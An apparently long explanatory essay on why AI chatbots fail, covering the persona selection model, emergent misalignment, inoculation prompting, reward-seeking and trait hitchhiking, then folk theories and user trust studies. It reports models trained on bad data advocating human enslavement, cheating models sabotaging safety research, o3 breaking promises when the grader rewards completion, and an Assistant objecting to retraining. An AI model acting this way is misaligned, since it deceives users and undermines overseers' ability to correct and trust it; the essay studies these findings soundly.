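> On Tuesday our chatbot told some customers that they had 90 days to claim a refund, but the limit is 28 days. The chatbot produced a plausible figure without looking up our refunds page. It may do this again, in the same confident wording as its correct answers. We recommend checking any deadline or amount it gives you against the refunds page. This did not affect train times, because the chatbot takes those from our timetable.

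"Got confused" suggests a passing state, so customers might expect the chatbot to be reliable once the confusion has passed. The new notice describes what happened and includes a warning that it may happen again. "Learned from its mistake" is false unless the company has retrained the model or changed the product around it. The old notice encourages customers to trust the chatbot in general again, while the new one makes clear that they should check deadlines and amounts but don't need to check train times.

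The second notice is more than three times as long as the first, and some customers won't finish it. If there is room for only one sentence, the most useful one tells customers what to check. The second notice is also harder to write, because someone has to find out whether the chatbot had looked up the refunds page. The company could have published the first notice without investigating anything.

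## Can the character an AI plays explain its failures?

Calling a chatbot a people-pleaser tells a listener more than calling one of its answers a guess, because a character trait suggests how the chatbot will behave in untested situations. Some AI researchers defend such explanations. They think a language model writes lines for a character, or persona, whose traits explain much of what a chatbot does, including some of its failures.

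### From simulators to the Assistant

A model can't continue a story well unless it keeps track of what the people in it want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by a Claude model that had only been pre-trained. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write the ending, the model has to represent in some form that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this. The same holds for speeches, interviews and forum arguments, so pre-training produces a model that can imitate many characters.

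In the 2022 essay "Simulators", a writer who uses the name janus described language models as playing characters, and in 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbot conversation as role play. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the two as one early account, in which a model can play many different short-lived characters and is itself deeply unlike a person. This account discourages people from taking a chatbot's words at face value, and Beckmann and Butlin count Shanahan and colleagues among those who urged caution about describing models in human terms.

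The persona selection model uses the same picture but leads to nearly the opposite advice. Marks and colleagues, who published it in February 2026 and don't claim the idea as their own, argue that post-training develops one particular character, which they call the Assistant. In their account, when someone types a question, the language model continues a dialogue between a user and the Assistant by predicting what the Assistant would say. Each post-training example serves as evidence that changes the model's implicit estimate of what the Assistant is like, and the Assistant's traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation so far can shift which one the model portrays.

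Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs or goals to the model itself, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, the character it plays. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language version of their argument, compares this to discussing Hamlet's psychology although Hamlet isn't real. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend predicting the Assistant's behavior by reasoning about it as one would about a person. For example, if the Assistant in Claude dislikes answering harmful requests, one can predict that it will also object to being retrained to answer them.

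### What sort of character would write this?

Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the example's reply to its prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

For example, suppose that before training, a model's Assistant could be any of 2,000 characters, of whom 100 (5%) are malicious and 1,900 are benign. Developers then train the model on replies in which the Assistant writes code with an unrequested security hole. If 50% of the malicious characters and 1% of the benign ones would do this, 50 malicious and 19 benign characters fit the evidence, so the malicious share rises from 5% to about 72%. If the user had requested insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, and every character would have complied, the reply would not be evidence of malice and the share would stay at 5%.

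| The reply in training (invented numbers) | Malicious characters who would write it (of 100) | Benign characters who would write it (of 1,900) | Malicious share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code that nobody requested | 50 | 19 | 72% |
| Insecure code that the user requested | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Insecure code that careless programmers also write | 50 | 570 | 8% |

The first row refers to a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models asserted that humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, with the strongest effects in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen. Researchers use the term emergent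 misalignment for general bad behaviour that results from training on a narrow set of bad examples. On the persona account, the training examples were evidence that the Assistant was malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and a character with those traits behaves differently everywhere.

The effect also occurs with characters that aren't evil. Marks and colleagues describe another experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, giving the number of US states as 38. Anyone who used those bird names in earnest probably lived at that time.

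The second row corresponds to a remedy called inoculation prompting, which two teams published in 2025. They kept the insecure code in the training examples but changed the user's prompt to an explicit request for insecure code. The resulting models did not become broadly misaligned. Anthropic similarly found that training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but that these effects disappeared when the training prompts included requests to cheat. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

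This is the best evidence for the persona explanation, because the two kinds of training contain almost the same code and differ mainly in what the code implies about its author. If models simply picked up bad habits from bad examples, we would not expect the results to differ. But inoculation is not a complete remedy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites work in which it still led to some undesirable behaviour.

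The third row of the table shows a weakness in the persona account. If 30% of benign characters would write such code out of ignorance, the malicious share rises only to 8%. Plenty of real programmers write insecure code without wishing anyone harm, and researchers disagree about how deliberate the code in these experiments looked. If the models had stayed benign, a supporter of the persona account could have explained that too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes such a case, in which models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning without becoming egregiously misaligned. Nobody can measure the 1% or the 30% in a model in advance, so asking what sort of character would write the code predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

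### Blazers, panic and borrowed traits

Some of a chatbot's odder statements make sense if it is playing a human character. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and even to have miscopied a number from the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Developers have no obvious reason to train models to say these things. Marks and colleagues explain that the model builds the Assistant largely from human characters, and sometimes portrays it as literally human.

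The blazer example also shows that "hallucinated" and a persona explanation can lead people to expect different errors. Someone who hears that Claude hallucinated may expect random false statements, while someone who hears the persona explanation would expect false statements that sound plausible from a human shop assistant. A customer who accepts the persona explanation should be especially doubtful when a chatbot promises to phone, visit or look into something personally.

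Other traits come from stories about AI. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differs from other AI assistants and supplied the start of a private thought about its "secret goal". The model completed the thought by giving its goal as making paperclips, a stock example in discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training encouraged paperclip production. They think the model picked a plausible secret for an AI character. The output is better evidence of what people have written about AI than of Claude's goals, though a user who saw it might take it as a confession.

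Descriptions of AI can therefore affect how AI behaves. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though they had never trained it on a German reply. Marks and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which adding descriptions of malign AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding benign ones made it behave better. News reports that an AI "lied" or "panicked" are the same general kind of description. These results don't show whether the ordinary amount of such reporting makes a measurable difference, because the researchers deliberately increased the share of these texts.

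While playing *Pokémon*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced text expressing panic, and its reasoning and decisions tended to be worse at those times. On the persona account, a model that has written panicked text goes on to predict what a panicking player would do, which includes playing badly. But a desperate position in the game might cause both the panicked text and the poor moves. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the position the same, add or remove the panicked sentences, and compare the next moves. If the panicked sentences made play worse, "it panicked" would be a fairly good explanation, even for someone who doubts that Gemini felt anything. Users could also treat panicked text as a sign to check the work, though calm text would not mean the work was correct.

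Evidence from inside the models also supports explaining failures by the character an AI plays. Researchers can identify patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts, and strengthen or weaken them. Marks and colleagues report that patterns for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active when a model processes text about people with those traits, and that strengthening the patterns produces the same traits in the Assistant. In versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned, one team found a "toxic persona" pattern that was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it increased the bad behaviour, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. Another team found patterns for "evil", sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate.

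*Whether, Not Which* (2026) also reports that tests for emotional content work as well on models' internal activity before post-training as after it, which fits the claim that post-training selects among human traits already present. This finding concerns how models represent emotion in text; it isn't evidence that a model has emotions, and it doesn't establish that "it was frustrated" explains any particular error. Marks and colleagues also caution that researchers may find it easier to recognise patterns that models acquire from human text than new ones. If so, the published findings would make chatbots' internal workings look more human than they are.

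### Which conclusions carry over from a human character

A persona explanation invites people to use everything they know about human character, and structure mapping describes how they will apply it. Suppose a manager learns that Tom, a new colleague, reported that a program had passed its tests when it had failed two. The manager may conclude that Tom hides other failures too, that he will be the same person tomorrow and remember the incident, and that shame will make him more careful. The manager will also assume that Tom can count the letters in a word. Someone who catches an AI agent making the same false report can draw all these conclusions about the agent.

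The first has the most support. Traits that go together in people often go together in models, as emergent misalignment shows. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen cheating accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem. But models learn these groupings from text, so experience with colleagues is an imperfect guide to them. For example, training a model to use old bird names can change how many US states it says there are, a link few managers would expect in a person.

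It is much less clear whether there is one continuous self. Beckmann and Butlin review several candidates for what "it" could refer to. The model is a poor candidate because it is a single mathematical function that takes part in a vast number of conversations at once and behaves very differently in them. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and the same chip may handle several users' conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin consider the strongest established candidate to be the model as it runs in a single conversation, which they call a virtual instance. But even this can break up, since some products switch between models partway through a chat. The philosopher David Chalmers would count the whole conversation as one individual despite the switch, while Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting partner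 in the conversation is an illusion.

Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward the results of its earlier processing. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction after 100 earlier tokens can draw on 64,000 links to them (8 in each of 80 layers for every earlier token). They conclude that there is real continuity within a conversation. However, none of the leading views implies that a user who complains on Monday and opens a new chat on Tuesday will necessarily meet the individual who received the complaint. Beckmann and Butlin's two newer candidates for that individual involve personas, which makes it more reasonable to expect a similar character on Tuesday, though a similar character need not remember the complaint.

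Memory of past errors is limited in the same way. Within a conversation, an earlier mistake is part of the text the model continues, but a new conversation includes it only if the product saved a note about it.

Remorse is an even worse guide. It keeps people from repeating a mistake because it lasts and changes what they do when the temptation returns. A chatbot can express remorse without any lasting change in its behaviour. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out in its preliminary reasoning that it is, but began its answer with "No", then reversed itself and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues attribute the mistake to a strong bias towards "No" on simple arithmetic questions of this form. The apology doesn't change that bias, so the next person to ask may well get the same "No". Persona explanations account well for the apology, since a polite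 person would apologise, but they give no reason to expect improvement.

Human limits of skill are also a poor guide to AI errors. Models with advanced mathematical ability have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". No familiar human character combines these abilities and failures. Marks and colleagues respond by distinguishing an author from a character. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not know the boiling point. The researchers think most bizarre errors are of the second kind, in which the model fails to portray a knowledgeable Assistant because it lacks the ability.

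That reply protects the theory but makes it somewhat less useful. The false date for Kalai's birthday is an author's error. The Assistant's character could help explain why the model gave a confident date at all, since a know-all answers where a cautious person wouldn't. But no one can use it to identify which birthdays the model has wrong, because that depends on the training text.

### A character with an incomplete script

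Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the model is an alien agent with its own goals and the Assistant is a mask it could take off. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the simulation and has no goals of its own, so any goals belong to the characters. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to portray, and the choices might serve an end that none of the characters has. For example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking could switch personas whenever a user seemed bored, even though none of the personas had the goal of holding anyone's attention.

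They show how this could complicate the word "lie". A company might train a chatbot to answer knowledgeably but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model may then portray Alice, who knows the results and pretends she doesn't. Or it may portray Alice most of the time but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, for questions about those Olympics. Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know, and the model isn't portraying Alice when it answers. The chatbot still misleads the user, but someone checking its characters for dishonesty would find none.

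In one experiment, Marks and colleagues found that the Assistant's preferences also appeared when the model was writing the user's words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user proposes to toss a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads means a probability problem about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the task that Claude prefers, whereas the same model before post-training typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. This could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, that it now expects stories to turn out as the Assistant would like, or that the Assistant's traits affect how it writes other characters. Marks and colleagues do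 not think the result shows which explanation is right.

Another difficulty is that a misaligned character may be inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of a Qwen model on six kinds of bad examples. They asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each, on topics such as discrimination and dangerous advice, and had another model rate how harmful the replies were. They also showed each copy descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled.

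Three of the copies, which had learned from risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports, gave at least one harmful reply to between 87 and 93% of the questions. They chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of trials, as a consistent villain would. The other three, which had learned from insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice, gave harmful replies to 65, 97 and 92% of the questions respectively, but chose the *aligned* description every time. When the copy trained on insecure code was shown one of its very harmful replies next to an alternative, it picked its own as the more typical only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless replies.

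These percentages are based on the worst of ten attempts, so a single reply was harmful less often. The pattern is still a problem for using persona explanations to predict behaviour. If Marks and colleagues replied that a wicked character may well claim to be good, as many fictional hypocrites do, their theory would fit both a model that admits to being misaligned and one that denies it, and would predict neither. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model doesn't specify how coherent a character will be. Their early analysis of the copies' internal activity suggests that harmful behaviour and self-description depend on separate patterns, so training can change one without changing the other much.

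This means a chatbot's answer to "are you trustworthy?" is weak evidence for users. Three of these six models would have passed if judged by that answer. The question has some value with people, because the person who answers it is the person who will act.

### Behaviour that follows the reward

Reinforcement learning offers a rival to the persona explanation. A grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model may learn to do whatever it represents the grader as rewarding, whether or not users or developers want that. Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. They distinguish it from earning high rewards, which a model can do without representing a grader.

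A model that does what its developers want is hard to distinguish from one that does what the grader rewards, because the two usually act alike. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite contents. According to one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed this. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

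The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

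o3 might look like a promise-breaker to someone who saw only the 87% and honest to someone who saw only the 9%, but neither trait predicts both results. The better predictor is what the model has learned about the grader, which ordinary users can't see. A supporter of personas could answer that this is also a human type, the student who cares only about what is on the exam. That comparison works quite well, and it sensibly predicts that behaviour will be worst where the student believes the examiner rewards something bad or isn't looking. But this student is a different character from the helpful Assistant that users meet. Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model may seek reward in programming tasks and follow other habits in ordinary chat.

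Reinforcement learning may not have this effect on every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding.

Even when a model has no representation of a grader, reinforcement learning can produce something that looks like a character trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how common a trait becomes after one training step. Let *s* be 1 if a reply shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which the step changes the reply's probability. Then

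change in the trait's frequency = covariance of ω and *s*

This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of a model's replies agree with a hint from the user. If a training step makes those replies 1.2 times as likely and all others 0.8 times as likely, agreement rises from 50% to 60%. That rise of 0.1 equals the covariance between agreement and the multipliers. This can happen even if agreement isn't a criterion in the reward, as long as replies that agree tend to score well.

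Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the final test. A user would call such a model a people-pleaser, but the training never rewarded it for winning approval. For a model that is bad at arithmetic, following a suggestion that is right half the time works better than picking one of four options at random.

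The two explanations lead to different expectations. An ordinary people-pleaser agrees most when agreement will be welcome, while this model should agree whenever a question resembles the ones it trained on. Both explanations can also be true of the same model. Soubki and colleagues offer their mechanism as a possible cause of emergent misalignment, and certain traits may occur together in rewarded replies because of the human characters in the pre-training text.

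Developers are increasing the amount of reinforcement learning, so it matters which explanation will become more accurate. In a simple mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is rare at first. Intuitively, a habit such as trusting hints earns reward in only some tasks, while working out what the grader will reward helps in nearly all of them. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations propose a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, because arguments about this have so far been mostly qualitative. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their model's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they consider it plausible that they will.

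Betley (2026), who led the original work on emergent misalignment, argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that the current vocabulary for describing models is probably holding back research, and that a better one would correspond to how training works. Betley proposes describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions and that gain or lose influence as training proceeds. "A pattern that favours the user's suggestion grew stronger" is clumsier than "it likes to please", but it doesn't imply that the AI is lonely, ashamed or in need of approval.

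### Dennett and the defence from successful prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known reason for describing a machine in mental terms without first settling whether it has a mind. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of nature and the thing's material state. From the design stance, they rely on what it is built to do, as when someone sets an alarm clock without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can still predict that it will take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win. Dennett held that talk of beliefs and desires is justified because such predictions reliably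 succeed.

Some philosophers now apply a similar standard to language models. Beckmann and Butlin describe interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree with Chalmers that interpretationism doesn't work for the model as a whole, because its behaviour varies too much between contexts. It is more likely to work for something narrower, such as the model in one conversation. This supports Marks and colleagues' decision to attribute goals to the Assistant and be more careful about attributing them to the model.

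The defence also sets a standard that a persona explanation can fail. Explaining a result afterwards is much easier than predicting it, and emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who found it. Marks and colleagues do make some predictions. They say that training a chatbot to protect confidential instructions by claiming not to know them should make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, while training it to reply that it can't disclose them should not. An experiment could show this prediction to be wrong, which makes it more valuable than another explanation of the blazer after the fact.

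Failures are the hardest cases for this kind of defence. Dennett's intentional stance assumes rationality, and he expected people to go back to a machine's design or physical state when it breaks down. For example, people explain a chess computer's failure to move during a power cut by the lack of power rather than by its motives. Persona explanations can go a little further because characters have faults, and malice, vanity or panic may predict a bad action that rationality wouldn't. They don't help with errors like miscounting the letters in "strawberry", which a person can predict only by knowing something about how the model processes text.

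### Researchers' questions and users' questions

Marks and colleagues wrote mainly for people who build AI systems. A developer choosing training examples wants to know how they will change a chatbot's behaviour over millions of conversations. Knowing a general tendency is useful for that, and the developer can check it by running the same test thousands of times. A user, however, has to decide whether to accept a single answer. The description "The Assistant is helpful and honest" applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it can change how much users trust the chatbot without helping them tell which answers are right.

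Explaining an AI's failures by its character could make users worse at judging when to trust it. When an honest person states a plain fact they are in a position to know, such as their own birthday, there is good reason to believe them. An honest Assistant character can still give a false date because the model playing it lacks the knowledge. Users who hear that a company has worked hard on its chatbot's character might reasonably trust it more with a secret or a delicate letter, but they would be mistaken to trust it more about a stranger's birthday.

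Persona explanations should be most useful where errors depend on the conversation. If the text so far affects which Assistant the model portrays, a user who has pressed for a particular answer should give less weight to the agreement that follows, and a user whose chat has gone badly may do better to start a new one than to argue. Marks and colleagues cite research in which emotional conversations moved models away from their usual Assistant character and led to more out-of-character behaviour. Someone who has spent an hour telling a chatbot about a divorce therefore has extra reason to check its legal advice elsewhere.

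Marks and colleagues draw their evidence from experiments on models and from their own experience working with them. To learn about users, researchers could adapt the experiment suggested earlier for the exam guesser and the dishonest salesman, giving one group a persona explanation and the other an account of training text and probabilities. Both groups should judge a set of answers that includes cases where the chatbot abandoned a correct answer under pressure, obscure facts, and simple counting tasks. If persona explanations work as their supporters hope, the first group should be better at spotting the answers that changed under pressure. It should have no advantage with the obscure facts, and it should do worse with the counting if its members also infer from the explanation that a clever character can count.

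## What do users believe about why AI fails?

Most chatbot users have never read about personas or reinforcement learning, but they still have to decide what to do when they get a false answer. They rely on a folk theory, an informal and often unstated account of how the system works. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, calls such accounts "folk" because people share them and pick them up from everyday experience and conversation, and "theories" because they apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide action.

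### Thermostats and hackers

Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about how they heated their homes. Some held the feedback theory, in which the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting only keeps it running for longer. Others held the valve theory, in which the dial controls how much heat flows, as a tap controls water. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory as wrong.

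Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal. When he was cold, he might turn it up high to heat the house quickly and then turn it down again, though he felt this was sinful and sometimes held back. He thought the person in the house keeps the temperature steady by balancing the heat coming in against the heat escaping. Someone in a New Jersey house may have acted on the same belief, since automatic records suggest the setting was changed at least once an hour whenever anybody was awake. Kempton had not interviewed that household, and concedes that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record.

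The valve theory is false but often leads to sensible behaviour. People who hold it turn the heating up when the weather gets colder, which is right in many houses because some rooms cool down more than the one with the thermostat. They also correctly expect a lower setting at night to save fuel. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, insisted that it saved nothing because the furnace had to warm the whole house again in the morning. He was wrong because a cooler house loses less heat, which the feedback theory doesn't account for. But the valve theory also leads people to adjust the dial for no benefit, and to waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down.

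Some people who held the feedback theory described the thermostat as "feeling it is too cold", and Kempton infers that they pictured a little person with a switch. This human metaphor went with a more accurate theory than the mechanical comparison with a gas pedal, which went with a false one. The little person is a good analogy because a thermostat detects the temperature and acts on it.

In computer security, a folk theory can leave people exposed to crime. *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) identified eight folk models among home computer users, four about viruses and other malicious software and four about hackers. People used these models to decide which security software to install and which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring the rest. For example, someone who believes hackers only target the rich has a reason to skip a security update. Wash adds that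 botnets, networks of home computers that criminals control remotely, exploit gaps in these models. A person who expects a virus to damage their own computer may not look for one that leaves it working and uses it to attack others.

Kempton and Wash both ask what a belief leads people to do, which is also a useful question about beliefs about AI. For example, a user might believe that a chatbot looks up every answer on the web. Many answers aren't looked up, but the belief might prompt the user to ask for a link and open it, which is a good way to catch a false date. The belief does harm if the user assumes the chatbot has already checked the date and so doesn't check it.

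### How researchers find out what people believe

In an interview, researchers can follow a person's reasoning from one situation to the next. Bill told Kempton he was ignorant about thermostats and couldn't give a technical description of one. But when Kempton asked how the thermostat worked in relation to what Bill did with it, Bill explained his theory at once. Someone with firm views on when to believe ChatGPT may likewise have no answer to a question such as "How does a language model work?"

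But an interviewer can also create the theory. Bill remembered that his parents' furnace had switched itself on and off at night, and decided that some advanced thermostats must regulate themselves. Seven months later he told Kempton that the interview questions had forced this idea on him and that he had since forgotten it.

Researchers also ask people to draw how a system works. A drawing can show whether someone imagines that answers come from a database, the whole internet or a human employee. It is less useful for showing what the person would do after the system makes a mistake.

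A quicker method is to have people complete a sentence such as "AI is like ... because ...". The reason they give can matter more than the comparison. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, one student compared generative AI to a friend because it is always there, and another because its answers are friendly and accurate. Only the second reason concerns whether to believe the answers. The study suggests that students who think of AI as human may trust it more and evaluate it less critically, but the metaphors alone can't show that.

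Surveys can estimate how common a belief is and whether it goes with particular habits. Researchers need to know which beliefs to ask about, so interviews usually come first. In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader followed up the earlier work on security by asking a large representative sample of American internet users what they believed about threats and what they regularly did to protect their computers. Survey answers can also depend on question order. Kempton cites a survey of 43 students who imagined coming home to a cold house. Between 24% and 46% would have set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted, depending on what the survey had already asked them about similar situations.

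All four methods rely on what people tell researchers. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a study of knowledge work, found that people often described their relationship to a chatbot in ways that didn't match how they behaved towards it. For example, someone may say it is only a tool and then argue with it as if it were a colleague.

### What people compare AI to

The largest collection of AI metaphors comes from the United States. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 people online for the best metaphor for how AI works, and told them that accuracy didn't matter. They recruited about a thousand people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, in samples that matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. After they removed some answers, including those that looked as if ChatGPT had written them,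 11,790 metaphors remained. They sorted most of these into 20 groups, first with software and then by their own judgement. The table shows ten of the groups.

| AI is like a ... | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
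| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

No single picture of AI dominates among users. When a journalist writes that a chatbot "made a mistake", some readers think of the chatbot as a calculator, others as a librarian or a genie, and they may expect different errors. Someone who thinks of it as a search engine might blame a false date on a bad website, while someone who thinks of it as an assistant might blame carelessness.

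To measure how human each metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in the sentence. The score is

log [(probability of "he" + probability of "she") ÷ probability of "it"]

A metaphor counts as human if its score is above zero. For example, "AI is a teacher" counts because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". By this measure, human metaphors became 34% more common over the period. The researchers also scored each answer for warmth and competence by comparing it with lists of words that people associate with these qualities. Warmth scores rose by 41%, while competence scores fell by 8%.

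The method scored some answers oddly. It rated "It grinds my gears" as warm, along with an answer that described AI as a computer that predicts the next word and understands nothing. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but if the method systematically misreads sarcasm or technical language, the averages could be wrong too. The trends also compare different people each month, so they don't show that any individual came to see AI as more human. The last answers date from August 2024, so the shares have probably changed since then.

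Participants then reported how much they trusted AI and whether they intended to use it. Differences in age, gender, ethnicity, AI use and survey date explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups explained another 3%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained 6% more, for a total of 21%. For willingness to use AI, the same additions raised the total from 10% to 18%. Metaphors therefore help predict a person's trust in AI, but most of the variation comes from other sources.

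Warmth and competence predicted trust better than human-likeness did. The 57 people who chose "thief", a human metaphor, tended to trust AI less, while "library", which isn't human, was associated with higher trust. Human metaphors weren't consistently linked to trust across demographic groups either. Women and non-binary participants used more of them than men did and trusted AI less, while older participants and people of colour also used more of them but trusted AI more. The kind of person someone has in mind seems to matter more for trust than whether they think of a person at all.

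Cheng and colleagues recommend describing AI as a tool because images such as a genie or a god could encourage over-reliance. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether people who think of AI as a tool are better at spotting its errors. They also asked participants how AI works, and only some answers mentioned failure. One participant compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time because he has a lot to say but doesn't understand the context. Although this metaphor is human, it scored low on warmth and competence, and it would give a user good reason to check AI's answers.

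### Which mental states go with taking advice

People can attribute several kinds of mental state to a chatbot, and not all of them are associated with relying on it. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) surveyed 410 American adults on how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as knowing, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. On a scale from 1 to 100, ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. When asked separately whether ChatGPT was conscious, about 43% of participants chose the lowest possible rating, and the rest allowed at least some possibility.

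The same people also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It contradicted the participants' answers on 39% of questions, and when it did, they switched 58% of the time.

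People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience, such as emotion, took it slightly less often. Those who believed more strongly that it was conscious did not take its advice more often. The data were about 50 times as probable if belief in consciousness and advice-taking were unrelated as if they rose together. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore less reliable on factual questions. They add that emotion might count in a chatbot's favour if the question were about a relationship.

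This suggests that human words for AI don't simply make people trust it more. Saying that a chatbot "panicked" attributes fear to it, while saying that it "lied" implies that it knew the answer and planned what to say. If the pattern in the study extends to descriptions of failure, readers told that a chatbot lied might think it knows more than readers told that it panicked. The study didn't test this, and "lied" also implies bad intentions, which none of the 20 ratings measured.

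People who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they didn't take more of its advice. From a questionnaire alone, it would have seemed that believing a chatbot is conscious leads people to rely on it.

Participants were barely more accurate after seeing the advice, going from 62.7% to 63.1% correct. Each question had only two possible answers, so a changed answer was either a correction or a new mistake, and participants made nearly as many new mistakes as corrections. Those who happened to receive more accurate advice were no more willing to accept it. The analysis of mental states was about how much advice people took, so it doesn't show whether seeing ChatGPT as intelligent helped anyone choose when to take it.

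### What users say about false and manipulative answers

Interviews and open-ended surveys come closer to showing why users think AI fails. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study how ordinary users explain chatbots. Their folk theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, how it works, what it is like, and what to expect from it. Users built these theories from technical terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", from their own conversations with chatbots, and from analogies with familiar objects. The theories shaped how they interacted with chatbots.

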